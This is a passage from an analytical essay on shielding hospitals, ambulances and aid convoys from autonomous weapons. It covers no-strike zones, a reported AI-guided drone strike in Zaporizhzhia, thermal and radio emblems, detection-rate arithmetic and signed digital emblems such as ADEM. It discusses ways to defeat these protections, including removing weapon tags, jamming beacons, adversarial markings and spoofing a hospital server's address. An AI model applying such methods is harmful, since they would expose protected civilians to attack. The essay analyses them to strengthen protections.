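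Live tracking would therefore put far less ground off limits, but it needs a working tracker on the trucks and a working link to the weapon. Jamming can affect the position readings of both the convoy and the weapon at once. If each has an error of 60 metres, and the errors are independent, the combined error is √(60² + 60²), or about 85 metres, and the navigation margin grows from 223 to 316 metres. If the reports stop, the zone has to keep expanding for as long as the convoy might still be moving. The software could limit the expansion to roads the trucks can use, but limiting it to the planned route would be dangerous because a convoy may leave that route, as the World Central Kitchen convoy did.

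### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Even with a perfect no-strike list, objects outside its keep-out zones are not necessarily lawful targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had sent it to that station, but onboard software chose the final target and had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

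The account comes from a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. The evidence for autonomy is still fairly strong. Meduza reports that the drones, about six in all, had no antennas for communicating with an operator and that none was transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers on board, with code that showed which kinds of objects the software was meant to attack.

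A list of the city's hospitals and aid warehouses would not have saved the three people, because a petrol station has no special protection and would probably not have been on it. A petrol station is still a civilian object unless it meets the test for a military objective. Propane tanks also stand beside homes, restaurants and clinics, and they look much the same whoever uses the gas. If the operators had no evidence that this station was serving the Russian military's enemy, the error began when they chose it, before the software selected anything.

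The danger grows if a weapon searches a whole district for anything that matches its target profile and is not on a no-strike list. Suppose the district contains 20 military lorries and 200 civilian ones, and the software flags 95 per cent of the military lorries and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It will flag 19 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, so about a third of its targets will be civilian. Keep-out zones around hospitals will protect only the civilian lorries inside them.

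The commander needs to account for the other lorries before launch. Article 36 argues that a cruder target profile may require stricter limits on where the weapon operates, and that the commander must understand which unintended objects match the profile. A commander might confine the weapon to a stretch of road that civilians have left. This also protects an unlisted clinic elsewhere, because the weapon is not allowed to attack there.

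Arkin's governor usefully requires a positive reason to attack as well as the absence of a prohibition, but the reason has to be sound. If someone writes the rule of engagement "attack propane tanks", the governor will treat every propane tank outside a keep-out zone as a permitted target.

The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antenna, so they could not have received a new entry for the no-strike list or an order to abort. According to the Ukrainian officials, the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could read its contents. If it had carried the coordinates of clinics, they could have read those too.

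The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there, before reaching the tanks. Checking only the predicted point of impact could miss this kind of accident, because the target may lie well outside every keep-out zone while the flight path passes a hospital. The software therefore also has to check the approach, including the places where the weapon could come down if it hits something on the way.

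## Making an emblem recognisable to a weapon's sensors

A keep-out zone does not protect a clinic that nobody has listed. The clinic can still display a protective emblem, and a weapon that recognised the emblem could hold fire without any other information about the building. But the red cross flag, which dates from 1864, works only if the observer can make out a red shape on a white background, and many weapons do not search for targets that way.

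The SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that finds its own targets. According to *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), it scans an area about 150 metres in radius with infrared, radar and microwave sensors. It attacks an object that meets at least two of three criteria (shape, material and temperature), without a human confirming the choice. Armies often use the same type of armoured vehicle for fighting and for carrying the wounded, so an armoured ambulance can meet all three criteria. A cross painted on its side does not change its shape, material or temperature.

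### Signals the law already allows

Annex I to Additional Protocol I sets out how medical units and vehicles can identify themselves. States amended it in 1993, but the original text, the ICRC's *Annex I (to the Protocol I)* (1977), already went well beyond paint. Medical units may light the emblem at night or make it from materials that "technical means of detection" can pick up. The annex adds three kinds of signal:

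- A flashing blue light identifies medical aircraft. No other aircraft may use it.
- A radio message in English, after a special priority signal, gives a medical transport's call sign, position, route and timing.
- Secondary surveillance radar, the system that lets air traffic controllers identify aircraft by coded replies, can use a code reserved for medical flights.

All these signals are optional, and they mostly suit aircraft and ships. The ICRC published a technical manual on them for naval and air force commanders, the *Manual for the use of technical means of identification by hospital ships* (1995). The 1977 text also lets belligerents agree on an electronic system for ambulances and medical ships, similar to the radar code. Two willing enemies could therefore give their ambulances a detectable signal without a new treaty, but they would have to build weapons that could receive it.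 For hospital buildings, the text provides little beyond a large, well-lit or specially made emblem.

### How far away an emblem is visible

In 1989 and 1990 the ICRC tested emblems with the help of the Swiss army and a British lifeboat service. *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) reports the results. Observers used the naked eye for every row of the table except the last.

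| Sign | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 10 m across | From the air, by day | No longer visible at 5,000 m |
| Flag 5 m across | From the air, by day | No longer recognisable at 3,000 m |
| Emblem 1 m across on an ambulance | From the air, by day | Not visible at 1,000 m, the shortest distance in that test |
| Emblem 2 m across on a lifeboat | From the air and at sea level | Recognisable up to about 700 m |
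| Armbands, tabards and helmets | From the ground, by day | Recognisable with certainty only at 100 m |
| Flashing blue light on a helicopter | By day | Recognisable up to 1.5 km at most |
| Flashing blue light on a helicopter | At dusk and at night | Recognisable up to 10 km |
| Boards 1 m across | At night, through a thermal camera | Cross invisible even at 50 m |

The weather was favourable for recognising the flags, but such weather occurs on only about one day in five. The red crescent was also much harder to recognise than a red cross of the same size.

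These distances leave a fast weapon little time. A drone diving at 50 metres a second covers 700 metres in 14 seconds, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers the same distance in less than three seconds.

A zoom lens lets a camera recognise an emblem from farther away, but only within a narrower field of view. Suppose a drone's camera records 1,920 pixels across a 30-degree field of view. At 1,000 metres the picture is about 536 metres wide, so each pixel covers 28 centimetres. The arms of the cross on Cauderay's boards were 20 centimetres wide, which is less than one pixel and too little for software to make out the shape. If the camera zooms in to 5 degrees, each pixel covers about 4.5 centimetres and the arms are four pixels wide, which may be enough. But the picture is then only 87 metres wide, so the drone has to choose something to zoom in on first. The emblem check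 therefore belongs between target selection and the strike, and it has to cover the target and everything else the warhead would hit.

The viewing angle also affects how visible an emblem is. Cauderay's observers looked down at about 20 degrees, and from that angle a flag lying flat on a roof appears only a third of its actual length. A weapon that approaches low may have no useful view of a roof emblem.

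Thermal cameras cannot distinguish the red and white parts of an ordinary emblem, because they record differences in temperature and both parts are equally warm. In the Swiss trials the boards showed up but the crosses did not, and engine heat hid the crosses on vehicles. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* reports that human operators using infrared targeting pods have the same difficulty, and that they also overlook emblems when they are concentrating on a supposed threat. If the Israeli drones that hit the World Central Kitchen cars at night were using thermal cameras, that could explain why their operators did not see the logos on the roofs.

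The ICRC found a partial remedy a few years later. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) describes an adhesive tape that strongly reflects thermal radiation. Tape facing upwards reflects the cold sky, so a cross made of it looks colder than its background. In November 1995 a Swiss aircraft flew over four taped flags, from 2 to 10 metres across, and the crosses were visible on its thermal camera by day and by night, though dew weakened the effect on one night. In an earlier test at sea, under rain and thick cloud, small taped crosses on a lifeboat were hard to make out on the thermal camera.

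Thermal tape seems the most practical technical aid to recognition. It needs no electricity, transmits nothing and works with cameras that many weapons already carry. The weapon's software would still need training to recognise a taped cross.

### A beacon, a database and a radio tag

Hinck and colleagues, most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, want an emblem that weapons can detect in several parts of the electromagnetic spectrum. For a fixed site such as a hospital, their 2024 design has five steps:

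1. A radar beacon at the hospital constantly transmits the hospital's position and a secure code.
2. A weapon that receives the signal uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. The weapon sends a query to a database to check that there is a protected site at that position and that the code is authentic.
4. The weapon sends a radio signal to an identification tag at the hospital. The tag uses RFID, the technology in many building access cards.
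5. When the tag replies, the weapon must stop its attack and leave the protected area.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version without a secure code, in which the weapon located the beacon and checked the database for a protected site there. The code makes a hospital's beacon harder to imitate, provided the weapon can check that the code is authentic.

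The beacon has a much longer range than the tag. Hinck and colleagues think it could reach a missile up to 30 seconds before impact, which they say would leave time to abort the attack or perhaps evacuate the building. A computer can easily abort within 30 seconds, but that is far too short to evacuate a ward full of patients. The tag works from a few metres to several kilometres away, depending on its type and surroundings, and walls or other radio signals can block it. If a missile flying at 250 metres a second first contacts the tag at 500 metres, it has two seconds to turn away.

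The design is weakest when one of the signals is missing. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a human could decide unclear cases, but a weapon that cannot reach the database may well be unable to reach a human either. In the sequence they describe, the weapon does not have to stop until the tag has replied, so a failure at any step could leave the hospital exposed. If the beacon signal, satellite position, database query and tag reply each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four would work only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), and the sequence would fail for nearly one hospital in five.

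Reversing the default would be safer. The weapon could hold fire as soon as it receives a plausible beacon signal and use the later steps only to decide whether to resume the attack. This would make a fake beacon more useful to an enemy, so the choice depends on how hard the code is to forge.

Storing the database on the weapon would remove the need for a radio link in step 3, but the database would then be little more than a no-strike list. A clinic that opened after the last update would fail the check, however strong its beacon's signal. To protect that clinic, the weapon must be able to confirm the code without looking up the site, which is possible if the code carries cryptographic proof of authenticity.

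Jamming could also block the beacon. An attacker might do this on purpose, and the hospital's own side might do it by accident while jamming radio signals to stop drones. A beacon also reveals the hospital's location to everyone within range. Syrian doctors who feared sharing their coordinates with Russia through the UN would probably not install a transmitter that broadcast them constantly.

Equipping weapons to detect the signal would be a large undertaking. Every new weapon would need the right receivers, and Hinck and colleagues propose that states retrofit or retire older ones. They also expect a signal that can stop an attack to be more tempting to misuse than a painted cross. Even a brief pause while a human decides whether to continue the attack gives the other side time to shoot the weapon down.

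The 2024 article also suggests a simpler sign for field hospitals. Some cruise missiles navigate by measuring the shape of the ground with radar and comparing it with a stored map. An army could arrange its hospital tents or containers in a large cross, which the missile could compare with a database of things it must not attack. This would need no transmitter, but it would help only against missiles that navigate this way and measure the ground finely enough to detect the cross. The article reports no trial of either idea.

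### Tagging every weapon instead

A medic on foot cannot carry a radar beacon, and a moving ambulance has no fixed position to record in a database. Hinck and colleagues therefore also suggest putting an RFID tag on every weapon. An autonomous weapon would read the tags and treat anyone without a tag as protected. Manufacturers of handheld weapons worldwide would have to fit tags that work on an agreed frequency, and someone would have to tag all existing handheld weapons.

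If tags identified people who were armed, civilians, who vastly outnumber medics and have no emblem, would not have to do anything to be safe. The weapon would need a positive sign that someone was armed, so it would not treat everything missing from a no-strike list as a target. If a tag failed, the weapon would hold fire, whereas a failed beacon could leave a hospital exposed to attack.

But a fighter who pries the tag off a rifle, or wraps it in foil, becomes immune to attack. Abusing the red cross requires displaying it, which a photograph can prove, whereas a fighter can abuse the tag system just by leaving the tag off. An enemy could also protect a whole battalion by jamming the tag readers.

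For the system to spare civilians, each army would have to make its soldiers detectable to the other side's weapons. Hinck and colleagues recognise that an enemy could use the tags to find and attack troops, and they want an international agreement prohibiting this. They doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to locate than they already are. That may be true of a large unit in the open, but it is much less convincing for a patrol trying to hide. No army seems likely to accept tagging, least of all one that expects its opponent to remove the tags.

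A tag also would not prove that its bearer was a lawful target. The 1977 Annex provides for civil defence workers who are permitted to carry light weapons, and aid convoys sometimes hire armed guards. A wounded soldier may be lying beside a tagged rifle. Hinck and colleagues propose software that learns to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers by their movements, using the tag signals. They cite as precedent a study that used tags to detect unusual behaviour among elderly people at home. Distinguishing a soldier crawling under fire from one crawling because of a leg wound would be much harder.

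### Weapons that only have to hold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a "minimally-just" weapon that has to recognise only what it must not attack, such as protected symbols, protected places and people who are surrendering. A human or another system chooses the target, and the added software can only cancel the strike. They describe Arkin's ethical governor, by contrast, as an attempt at a "maximally-just" machine, because it has to judge everything that makes an attack permissible, including proportionality.

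The main argument for this design is that the software's mistakes do not directly cause additional attacks. If it mistakes a red awning for a red cross, the military loses a strike, and if it overlooks a real cross, the weapon does what it would have done without the software. The software could still do harm indirectly if commanders relied on it and took less care over where they sent the weapon.

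In Galliott and Scholz's design, the weapon responds only to an emblem that the attack's planners did not expect. If the planners already know that a building displays a red cross and have decided to attack it anyway, the software does not interfere. This stops an enemy from protecting a known command post by painting a cross on it, but it also means that a commander who wants to destroy a hospital only has to record its emblem as expected. The distinction between expected and unexpected emblems suits a weapon whose target a human has chosen. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target, nobody has examined that object beforehand, so nearly every emblem it detects will be unexpected.

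Critics point out that an enemy can deceive image-recognition software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers marked stop signs to look worn, and the software classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Similar markings could hide a red cross from a weapon without people noticing. Galliott and Scholz reply that the researchers had cropped the pictures by hand and tested only software that labels an object someone has already found. Another team used software that finds signs in a whole scene before labelling them, and it recognised the stop signs every time. This result answers the first experiment but does not show that such software is safe from an enemy with time to practise. Galliott and Scholz themselves call for more research.

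They would also publish the software and its training pictures, so that poorer states could use them and researchers could look for weaknesses. An enemy could study them too, but the developers could still fix weaknesses that outsiders found before a war.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports a later demonstration of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object-detection program, on video of a mobile military hospital. The program drew boxes around tents and trucks and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. When a cross lies inside the box for a tent, the software can classify the tent as medical. Devitt and colleagues think this technology might have saved lives in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition mistook hospitals displaying the red crescent for military targets and hit them. Most of those strikes were against targets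 that came up at short notice, which left little time to consult a no-strike list. An automatic check would suit such cases if the aircraft's camera could show the emblem.

The demonstration shows that off-the-shelf software can find a clear red cross in a video, but not how often it would succeed through dust, from a steep angle or with a torn flag. There is no known published detection rate for protective emblems under such conditions.

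### What a detection rate would mean

Without measurements, an invented example can still show which numbers matter. Suppose autonomous weapons examine 10,000 candidate objects during a campaign, and 200 of them bear a genuine emblem. The software detects 95 per cent of the genuine emblems and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other objects.

It then finds 190 of the 200 protected objects and misses ten. It also raises 98 false alarms, because 1 per cent of 9,800 is 98. The share of alarms that are genuine is

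190 / (190 + 98) = 66%

so about 34 per cent of alarms are false, even though the software is right about 99 per cent of unmarked objects. Genuine emblems are rare, so a small error rate among everything else produces many false alarms.

If 5 per cent of the other 9,800 objects, or 490, carry fake emblems, and the software responds to fakes as often as to genuine emblems, it raises about 466 alarms for the fakes and 93 for the remaining objects. Only about 25 per cent of all alarms are genuine in this case. The table shows two more cases.

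| Case | Genuine emblems missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 98 | 66% |
| The same, with fake emblems on 5% of other objects | 10 | 559 | 25% |
| More sensitive setting: 99% detection, 5% false alarms | 2 | 490 | 29% |
| Poor visibility: 50% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 98 | 51% |

A commander who switched the software off because three emblem alarms in four are false would expose the 190 protected objects it had found. In the case with fakes, the alarms rule out attacks on only 559 of the 9,800 other objects, or about 6 per cent. How much this hampers the commander depends on what the fakes are attached to. A bakery with an unauthorised red cross was not a lawful target anyway, but being unable to attack 466 ammunition lorries would be a serious loss.

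The more sensitive setting saves eight more protected objects but causes 392 more false alarms. A military that wants to protect hospitals might accept that, especially if the weapon can keep searching. Poor visibility harms the people the emblem is meant to protect far more than fakes do, because it leaves 100 protected objects undetected. Larger flags and thermal tape may therefore save more lives than a better algorithm.

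An emblem detector also works best alongside a no-strike list. If the list covers 180 of the 200 protected objects, the detector has to find only the other 20, and at a 95 per cent detection rate it would miss one. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes the two safeguards fail independently. An improvised clinic in a cellar is more likely than a city hospital to be missing from the list and to have a small emblem or none.

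### A pass-or-fail test

The US Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, according to *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security after the 2026 strike on the school in Minab. The article also suggests that protective emblems may be missing from the training data, or that the software may treat them as background noise. This is plausible because battlefield video consists largely of combat and lawful targets, but outsiders cannot check the military's training data.

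A Just Security article proposes that the Pentagon's testers add a pass-or-fail test, which a targeting algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protective emblem was present. Before deployment, regional commanders would also have to certify that a system had been validated for local conditions, including the aid organisations working there. The ICRC, perhaps with OCHA, would set up a group to develop training data and standards. The article recommends this approach over waiting for a new electronic emblem, which it argues faces major technical obstacles.

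Testing whether a weapon can recognise the protective emblems is a sensible first demand, because the emblems already exist and the test doesn't need an enemy's agreement. It would do less for aid organisations, many of which use their own logos. A system could pass a test on the red cross and still treat a World Central Kitchen car as unmarked. Aid convoys can also look military, because they often travel in organised groups and armoured vehicles.

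The value of a pass would depend on the number and variety of trials. A weapon that misses one emblem in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰). So 300 flawless trials are fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, but only under the conditions of those trials. Three emblems (the cross, the crescent and the newer red crystal), two kinds of camera and four distances make 24 combinations, and 300 trials of each would come to 7,200. Many of these could use recorded or simulated video, but some would have to use real flags in rain, smoke and darkness.

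The test would also need a limit on false alarms, or a system that never recommended any strike would pass.

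## Authenticating an emblem with digital signatures

Anyone can paint a red cross, and a camera cannot detect whether the painter had the right to use it. A digital signature can show who issued an emblem and whether anyone has altered it since, and the ICRC is developing a digital emblem that uses such signatures. But the project protects computer systems, and it does not yet provide several things a drone would need in order to spare a building.

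A signer has two keys, which are large numbers that software generates as a pair. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key and a message, such as "this server belongs to a hospital", to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the message. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for the changed message without the private key. But a valid signature does not show that the message is true or that the public key belongs to a hospital. An army could generate its own pair and use a hospital's name. An authority that the message's reader already trusts can confirm who owns the key by signing a second message that names the key and its owner.

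### How the ICRC's emblem works

Deleting a hospital's patient data during a war is illegal (ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati, *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*), but an intruder may not know that a server belongs to a hospital. The ICRC has been working on a way to mark such systems since 2020. After nearly four years of consultations, it settled on ADEM, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ICRC, *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*). Researchers at ETH Zurich designed ADEM. The emblem creates no new legal protection and does not replace ordinary cybersecurity (ICTjournal, *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques*, 2026).

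One of the ICRC's examples involves something close to an autonomous weapon. A state releases malware that spreads by itself through the computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The state then discovers that some of the computers carry emblems and belong to a hospital, so it changes the malware to avoid them.

ADEM's lead designer, Felix Linker, sets out the procedure in a technical specification (Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*):

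1. An authority, such as a state, signs an endorsement of the organisation that runs the hospital. The endorsement identifies the organisation's public key. It can also limit the emblems the organisation may issue, for example to certain internet addresses or a maximum lifetime.
2. The organisation signs an emblem that lists the domain names or internet addresses of the protected computers, with a start time and an expiry time.
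3. The organisation makes the emblem and endorsements available. It can do so through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, or in small packets of data sent over the network.
4. Someone who plans to attack a computer looks for an emblem that covers its name or address.
5. The attacker's software checks the signatures, the expiry times and the limits in the endorsements. It also checks whether an authority the attacker trusts has signed any of them.

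The emblem that Linker prints as an example is valid for about 31 days.

The check has eight possible results, ranging from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by a trusted authority. Linker strongly advises against accepting a signature from an unknown key with nothing else to support it. In an emergency, an organisation without endorsements can give out its public key by some other route. Organisations that use endorsements must record their main keys in public logs, which prevents them from later denying that they used those keys and provides evidence against any that sign a false emblem.

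Linker lets attackers choose which authorities to trust, and suggests that armed forces could use the keys of their own state or its allies. Those keys would not help much in authenticating an enemy hospital's emblem, because its endorsement will usually come from the enemy's government. An emblem can carry several endorsements, so a neutral state or an aid organisation could add its own. But the ICRC has left open who may certify that an organisation is humanitarian, among other questions, until the project's next phase, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). A military would need an answer before loading any keys into a weapon.

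### Why the emblem has to meet four conditions

The emblem has to work for both the attacker who checks it and the hospital that displays it. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) derives four requirements from this.

The emblem must be authentic, because attackers will ignore it if their targets can fake it.

Attackers must also be able to check for an emblem without being detected. If a hospital's network could detect each check, an army could treat it as a sign that someone was preparing an attack, and attackers would stop checking. *ADEM* (2023), the paper that introduced the design, calls this property covert inspection. D'Cunha and Vignati compare it to looking at a red cross on a roof, which does not alert anyone inside. Someone usually handles a query sent over the internet, so Fainchtein and colleagues allow designs in which an attacker hides among many others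 making similar queries.

Organisations must be able to remove their emblems, because displaying one can attract attacks. Fainchtein and colleagues count an emblem as removed only if nobody can find out afterwards that it was ever there, so letting it expire is not enough. This is hard with signed data, because anyone who saved a copy can still verify the signature. Designers therefore have to specify who might learn about a removed emblem, and under what conditions.

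Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, is more optimistic about visibility. He says in Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* that some people may have feared in 1864 that the red cross would draw fire on ambulances, but the opposite happened. Still, after the attacks on notified clinics in Syria, an organisation facing a similar enemy has good reason to want the option of not displaying the emblem.

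Finally, the system must have no central authority. States and other competent bodies already authorise the use of the red cross, and the ICRC wants to keep it that way. A central register would let one organisation withdraw any hospital's emblem and would give hackers a single target. But without one, there is no single set of trusted keys that every military could load into its weapons.

### Standards, trials and treaty law

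In July 2025 a working group on digital emblems started at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that develops technical standards for the internet. Its charter, on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, calls for the group to complete the requirements, then a general architecture, then a protocol for finding and checking emblems through the DNS. The group planned a final call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. In July 2026 it was still revising them and had adopted no other document. ADEM and the architecture documents, including Jensen's *DIEM Architecture Example* (2026), were still individual proposals.

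Testing of digital emblems has progressed further than standardisation. A prototype of ADEM had its first test with NATO in a military exercise in 2025, according to the abstract of a talk by its designer, Linker (*The digital emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace*). Several national Red Cross societies have also tried it. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented the prototype at CERN in Geneva and launched a second phase of testing and refinement, which Swissinfo expects to take several years. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost the organisations that use it.

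States would also have to define the digital emblem in treaty law. Gisel explains that their duty to suppress misuse of the red cross would then apply fully to it. They could amend Annex I to Additional Protocol I, which already defines the flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer. An amended annex would not bind states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel, and a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

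If states define the digital emblem only for computer systems, they will have to return to the subject before it can protect buildings. The current standards work has the same limit. The IETF group's charter requires every emblem to identify what it protects by a full internet domain name, such as "records.hospital.example". *Digital Emblems* (Deccio, Fainchtein and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 version of the requirements, covered only digital resources. The July version also allows for a place or a thing, but the domain-name rule still applies, and emblems under the law of war mark only digital services.

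Fainchtein and colleagues include a use closer to what a drone needs. An emblem for wetlands protected under the Ramsar Convention might have to let someone look up whether a given location is protected. They also mention that a later standard could tie an emblem to an object through a short-range radio chip attached to it.

### Copying a genuine emblem

A valid signature cannot stop someone from using a genuine emblem to shield the wrong computer. Suppose an army controls a network that includes a hospital server and a military one. If the emblem is published through the DNS, the army can give the military server the hospital server's internet address. It can also route the military server's traffic through the hospital server, so that both appear to be the same machine.

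*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes these attacks on ADEM and proposes a remedy. It assumes that the attacker has already planted a small program on a computer it is considering as a target. The program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server the attacker controls. On a protected computer, a secure part of the processor adds a token to every such connection. To make the token, it reads the program's memory at places that depend on the connection's secret key and computes a fingerprint, *w*. The attacker knows what its own program's memory should contain and computes the expected fingerprint, *w′*. If the two fingerprints match, the program and the secure part of the processor are on the same machine.

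The attacker must be able to compare the fingerprints without learning anything else about the computer. The calculation uses a fixed public element *g* of a mathematical group in which recovering an exponent is infeasible:

1. The secure hardware sends a random element *u*.
2. The attacker's server chooses a secret number *s* and replies with v = g^s · u^(w′).
3. The hardware chooses a secret number *t* and returns y = g^t and z = v^t · u^(−wt).
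4. The attacker checks whether z = y^s.

Substituting *v* gives z = g^(st) · u^((w′−w)t). The last factor equals 1 when the fingerprints match, so z = y^s. Otherwise it hides *w*, and the attacker learns only that one guess was wrong. Once encoded, *v* looks like the random number that any server sends when a connection opens, so the computer's owner cannot tell that a check is taking place.

Liskij and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that if nobody has broken into the hardware, a successful check means the planted program and genuine secure hardware are on the same registered device. They also proved that the exchange itself does not reveal the check, even to an owner who controls the whole computer and knows the hardware's secrets. The owner might still discover the planted program by other means.

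In tests on a laptop, averaged over 1,000 runs, the token added about 144 milliseconds to opening each connection, which otherwise took about 20 milliseconds. The attacker's server needed less than a millisecond extra. These delays are tolerable, but the design needs special hardware in every protected computer and an attacker skilled enough to break in unnoticed. The prototype also disrupted connections to servers that use OpenSSL, a common encryption library, because OpenSSL no longer supports a message type the prototype uses.

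A failed check does not show that a computer is unprotected, because someone may have interfered with the token.

### Whiteflag

The Whiteflag protocol is an open standard that already covers physical objects. Organisations use it to send messages such as protective signs, emergency signals and status reports over a blockchain, a type of shared ledger that the USAID prototype also used. Devitt and colleagues suggest that command systems, vehicle transponders and smart weapons could all use these messages. One of those colleagues, Timo Schless, helped develop Whiteflag.

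Recipients of a Whiteflag message can verify who sent it, and senders can encrypt it so that only chosen parties can read it. When communications fail, each copy of the ledger keeps a record of what was available at the time, and the copies synchronise once the link returns. The developers tested Whiteflag on a trial network of the Ethereum blockchain. Whiteflag has reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means it works but still needs operational testing.

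A Whiteflag message stays on the ledger permanently. This helps investigators after an attack but conflicts with the ICRC's requirement that an emblem be removable. A clinic that sends its position to a belligerent can later cancel the sign, but the position remains on the ledger. Encryption limits who can read it only while the keys stay secret and every recipient is trustworthy.

Public blockchains can also be slow. Bitcoin, one of the networks Whiteflag can use, adds a block of messages about every ten minutes. An ambulance travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 7 kilometres in that time, so a blockchain this slow suits fixed clinics much better than moving vehicles.

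### What a drone would need

A signed message to a drone would have to contain the clinic's outline and the coordinate format, because a name such as "records.hospital.example" does not indicate which building to avoid. The weapon's software could then draw a keep-out zone around the clinic, as it does for an entry on a no-strike list. To stop a corrupt official from declaring a whole city to be a hospital, an endorsement could let the clinic's organisation declare only sites in one province and below a certain size, much as ADEM endorsements restrict internet addresses.

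The drone also has to check the emblem without a network. Fainchtein and colleagues say that the general architecture must not assume internet access, although the IETF group's first protocol will use the DNS. A crew could load the authorities' public keys before launch, and the clinic could transmit its emblem together with all the endorsements. If the emblem and endorsements came to 2 kilobytes, a slow radio link of 10 kilobits a second would deliver them in 1.6 seconds. The drone would not reveal its presence by listening, but it could if it had to query a radio tag at the clinic, as Hinck and colleagues propose.

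Tying an emblem to a place makes simple copying useless. If an army records the clinic's transmission and replays it at an ammunition depot 3 kilometres away, the signed outline still surrounds the clinic. The weapon would wrongly spare the depot only if its estimate of its own position or the target's were also wrong. The clinic's keep-out zone would still protect a depot next door, and an authorised official could still sign a depot's coordinates as a clinic's.

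An ambulance is harder to protect because its position changes. Its transmitter could sign a new position and time every few seconds, so a recording of the signal would soon be useless. But if soldiers stole the transmitter and bolted it to an army lorry, its signatures would still be valid and its position correct.

Timing the reply to a challenge, a technique called distance bounding, can help determine where a transmitter is. Light and radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a reply arrives within one microsecond of the challenge, the transmitter is at most 150 metres away. Liskij and colleagues reject the technique for computers because the attacker would have to be close by and the target would have to cooperate openly. A drone is often close enough to use it, but would still have to send a challenge, which makes the check detectable. The timing also would not reveal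 that a transmitter on a lorry had been stolen.

Signatures may be useful sooner for no-strike lists than for transmitters. A weapon that accepts new keep-out zones in flight has to reject false ones sent by an enemy. If a trusted authority has signed the entry for a new clinic, the weapon can verify it regardless of which radio or relay delivered it. The crew could also load signed entries for the whole area before launch, so the clinic would not have to transmit anything.

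### A clinic whose entry lasts 24 hours

Fainchtein and colleagues require any authorisation system to account for stolen keys, for example through short-lived or revocable credentials. Suppose an aid organisation's head office signs a new entry for a clinic every hour, each valid for 24 hours, and the clinic transmits the latest one. If fighters seize the clinic and its transmitter, head office stops signing and the last entry expires within a day. If the clinic is still treating patients but loses its link to head office for three days, its entry also expires within a day, and a drone would receive the same expired entry as if the clinic had been seized.

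| Lifetime of each entry | Longest it stays valid after fighters seize the transmitter | Time the clinic has no valid entry during a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 66 to 67 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 to 49 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | None |
| 31 days | 31 days | None |

The clinic could avoid the outage problem by signing its own entries. But fighters who seized the clinic might then capture its private key, and could keep signing entries until the key's endorsement expired or someone revoked it.

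An attacker acting in bad faith could also exploit expiry by jamming the clinic's link, waiting a day and then claiming that its drone found no valid emblem. As with an expired entry on a no-strike list, the weapon should keep avoiding the clinic, perhaps for another month, while people find out what has happened there. Fighters who had seized the clinic would be safe from such weapons for that month, but not from weapons under direct human control.

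An organisation could instead issue a long-lived entry that it can cancel. The crew would load a signed list of cancellations before launch. Linker recommends a similar method for the website certificates that support ADEM, with lists that browsers can check offline. A missed cancellation, like a missed removal from a no-strike list, is much less dangerous than a missed renewal. Cancellation therefore suits fixed hospitals better, but short lifetimes make more sense for ambulance transmitters, which are easier to steal.

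Both methods need a reliable clock. Satellite navigation also supplies the time, so an enemy that sends false signals might make a valid entry appear to have expired. An ordinary quartz clock on board drifts by only a few seconds a day, so it can be used to detect a false jump of several hours.

### Proving that the attacker saw the emblem

Investigators of a strike on a marked clinic would want to know whether the attacker could have read the emblem, and whether it did. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of proof:

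- **Level 1:** The emblem was available at the time, and the attacker could have verified it.
- **Level 2:** The attacker also obtained the emblem.
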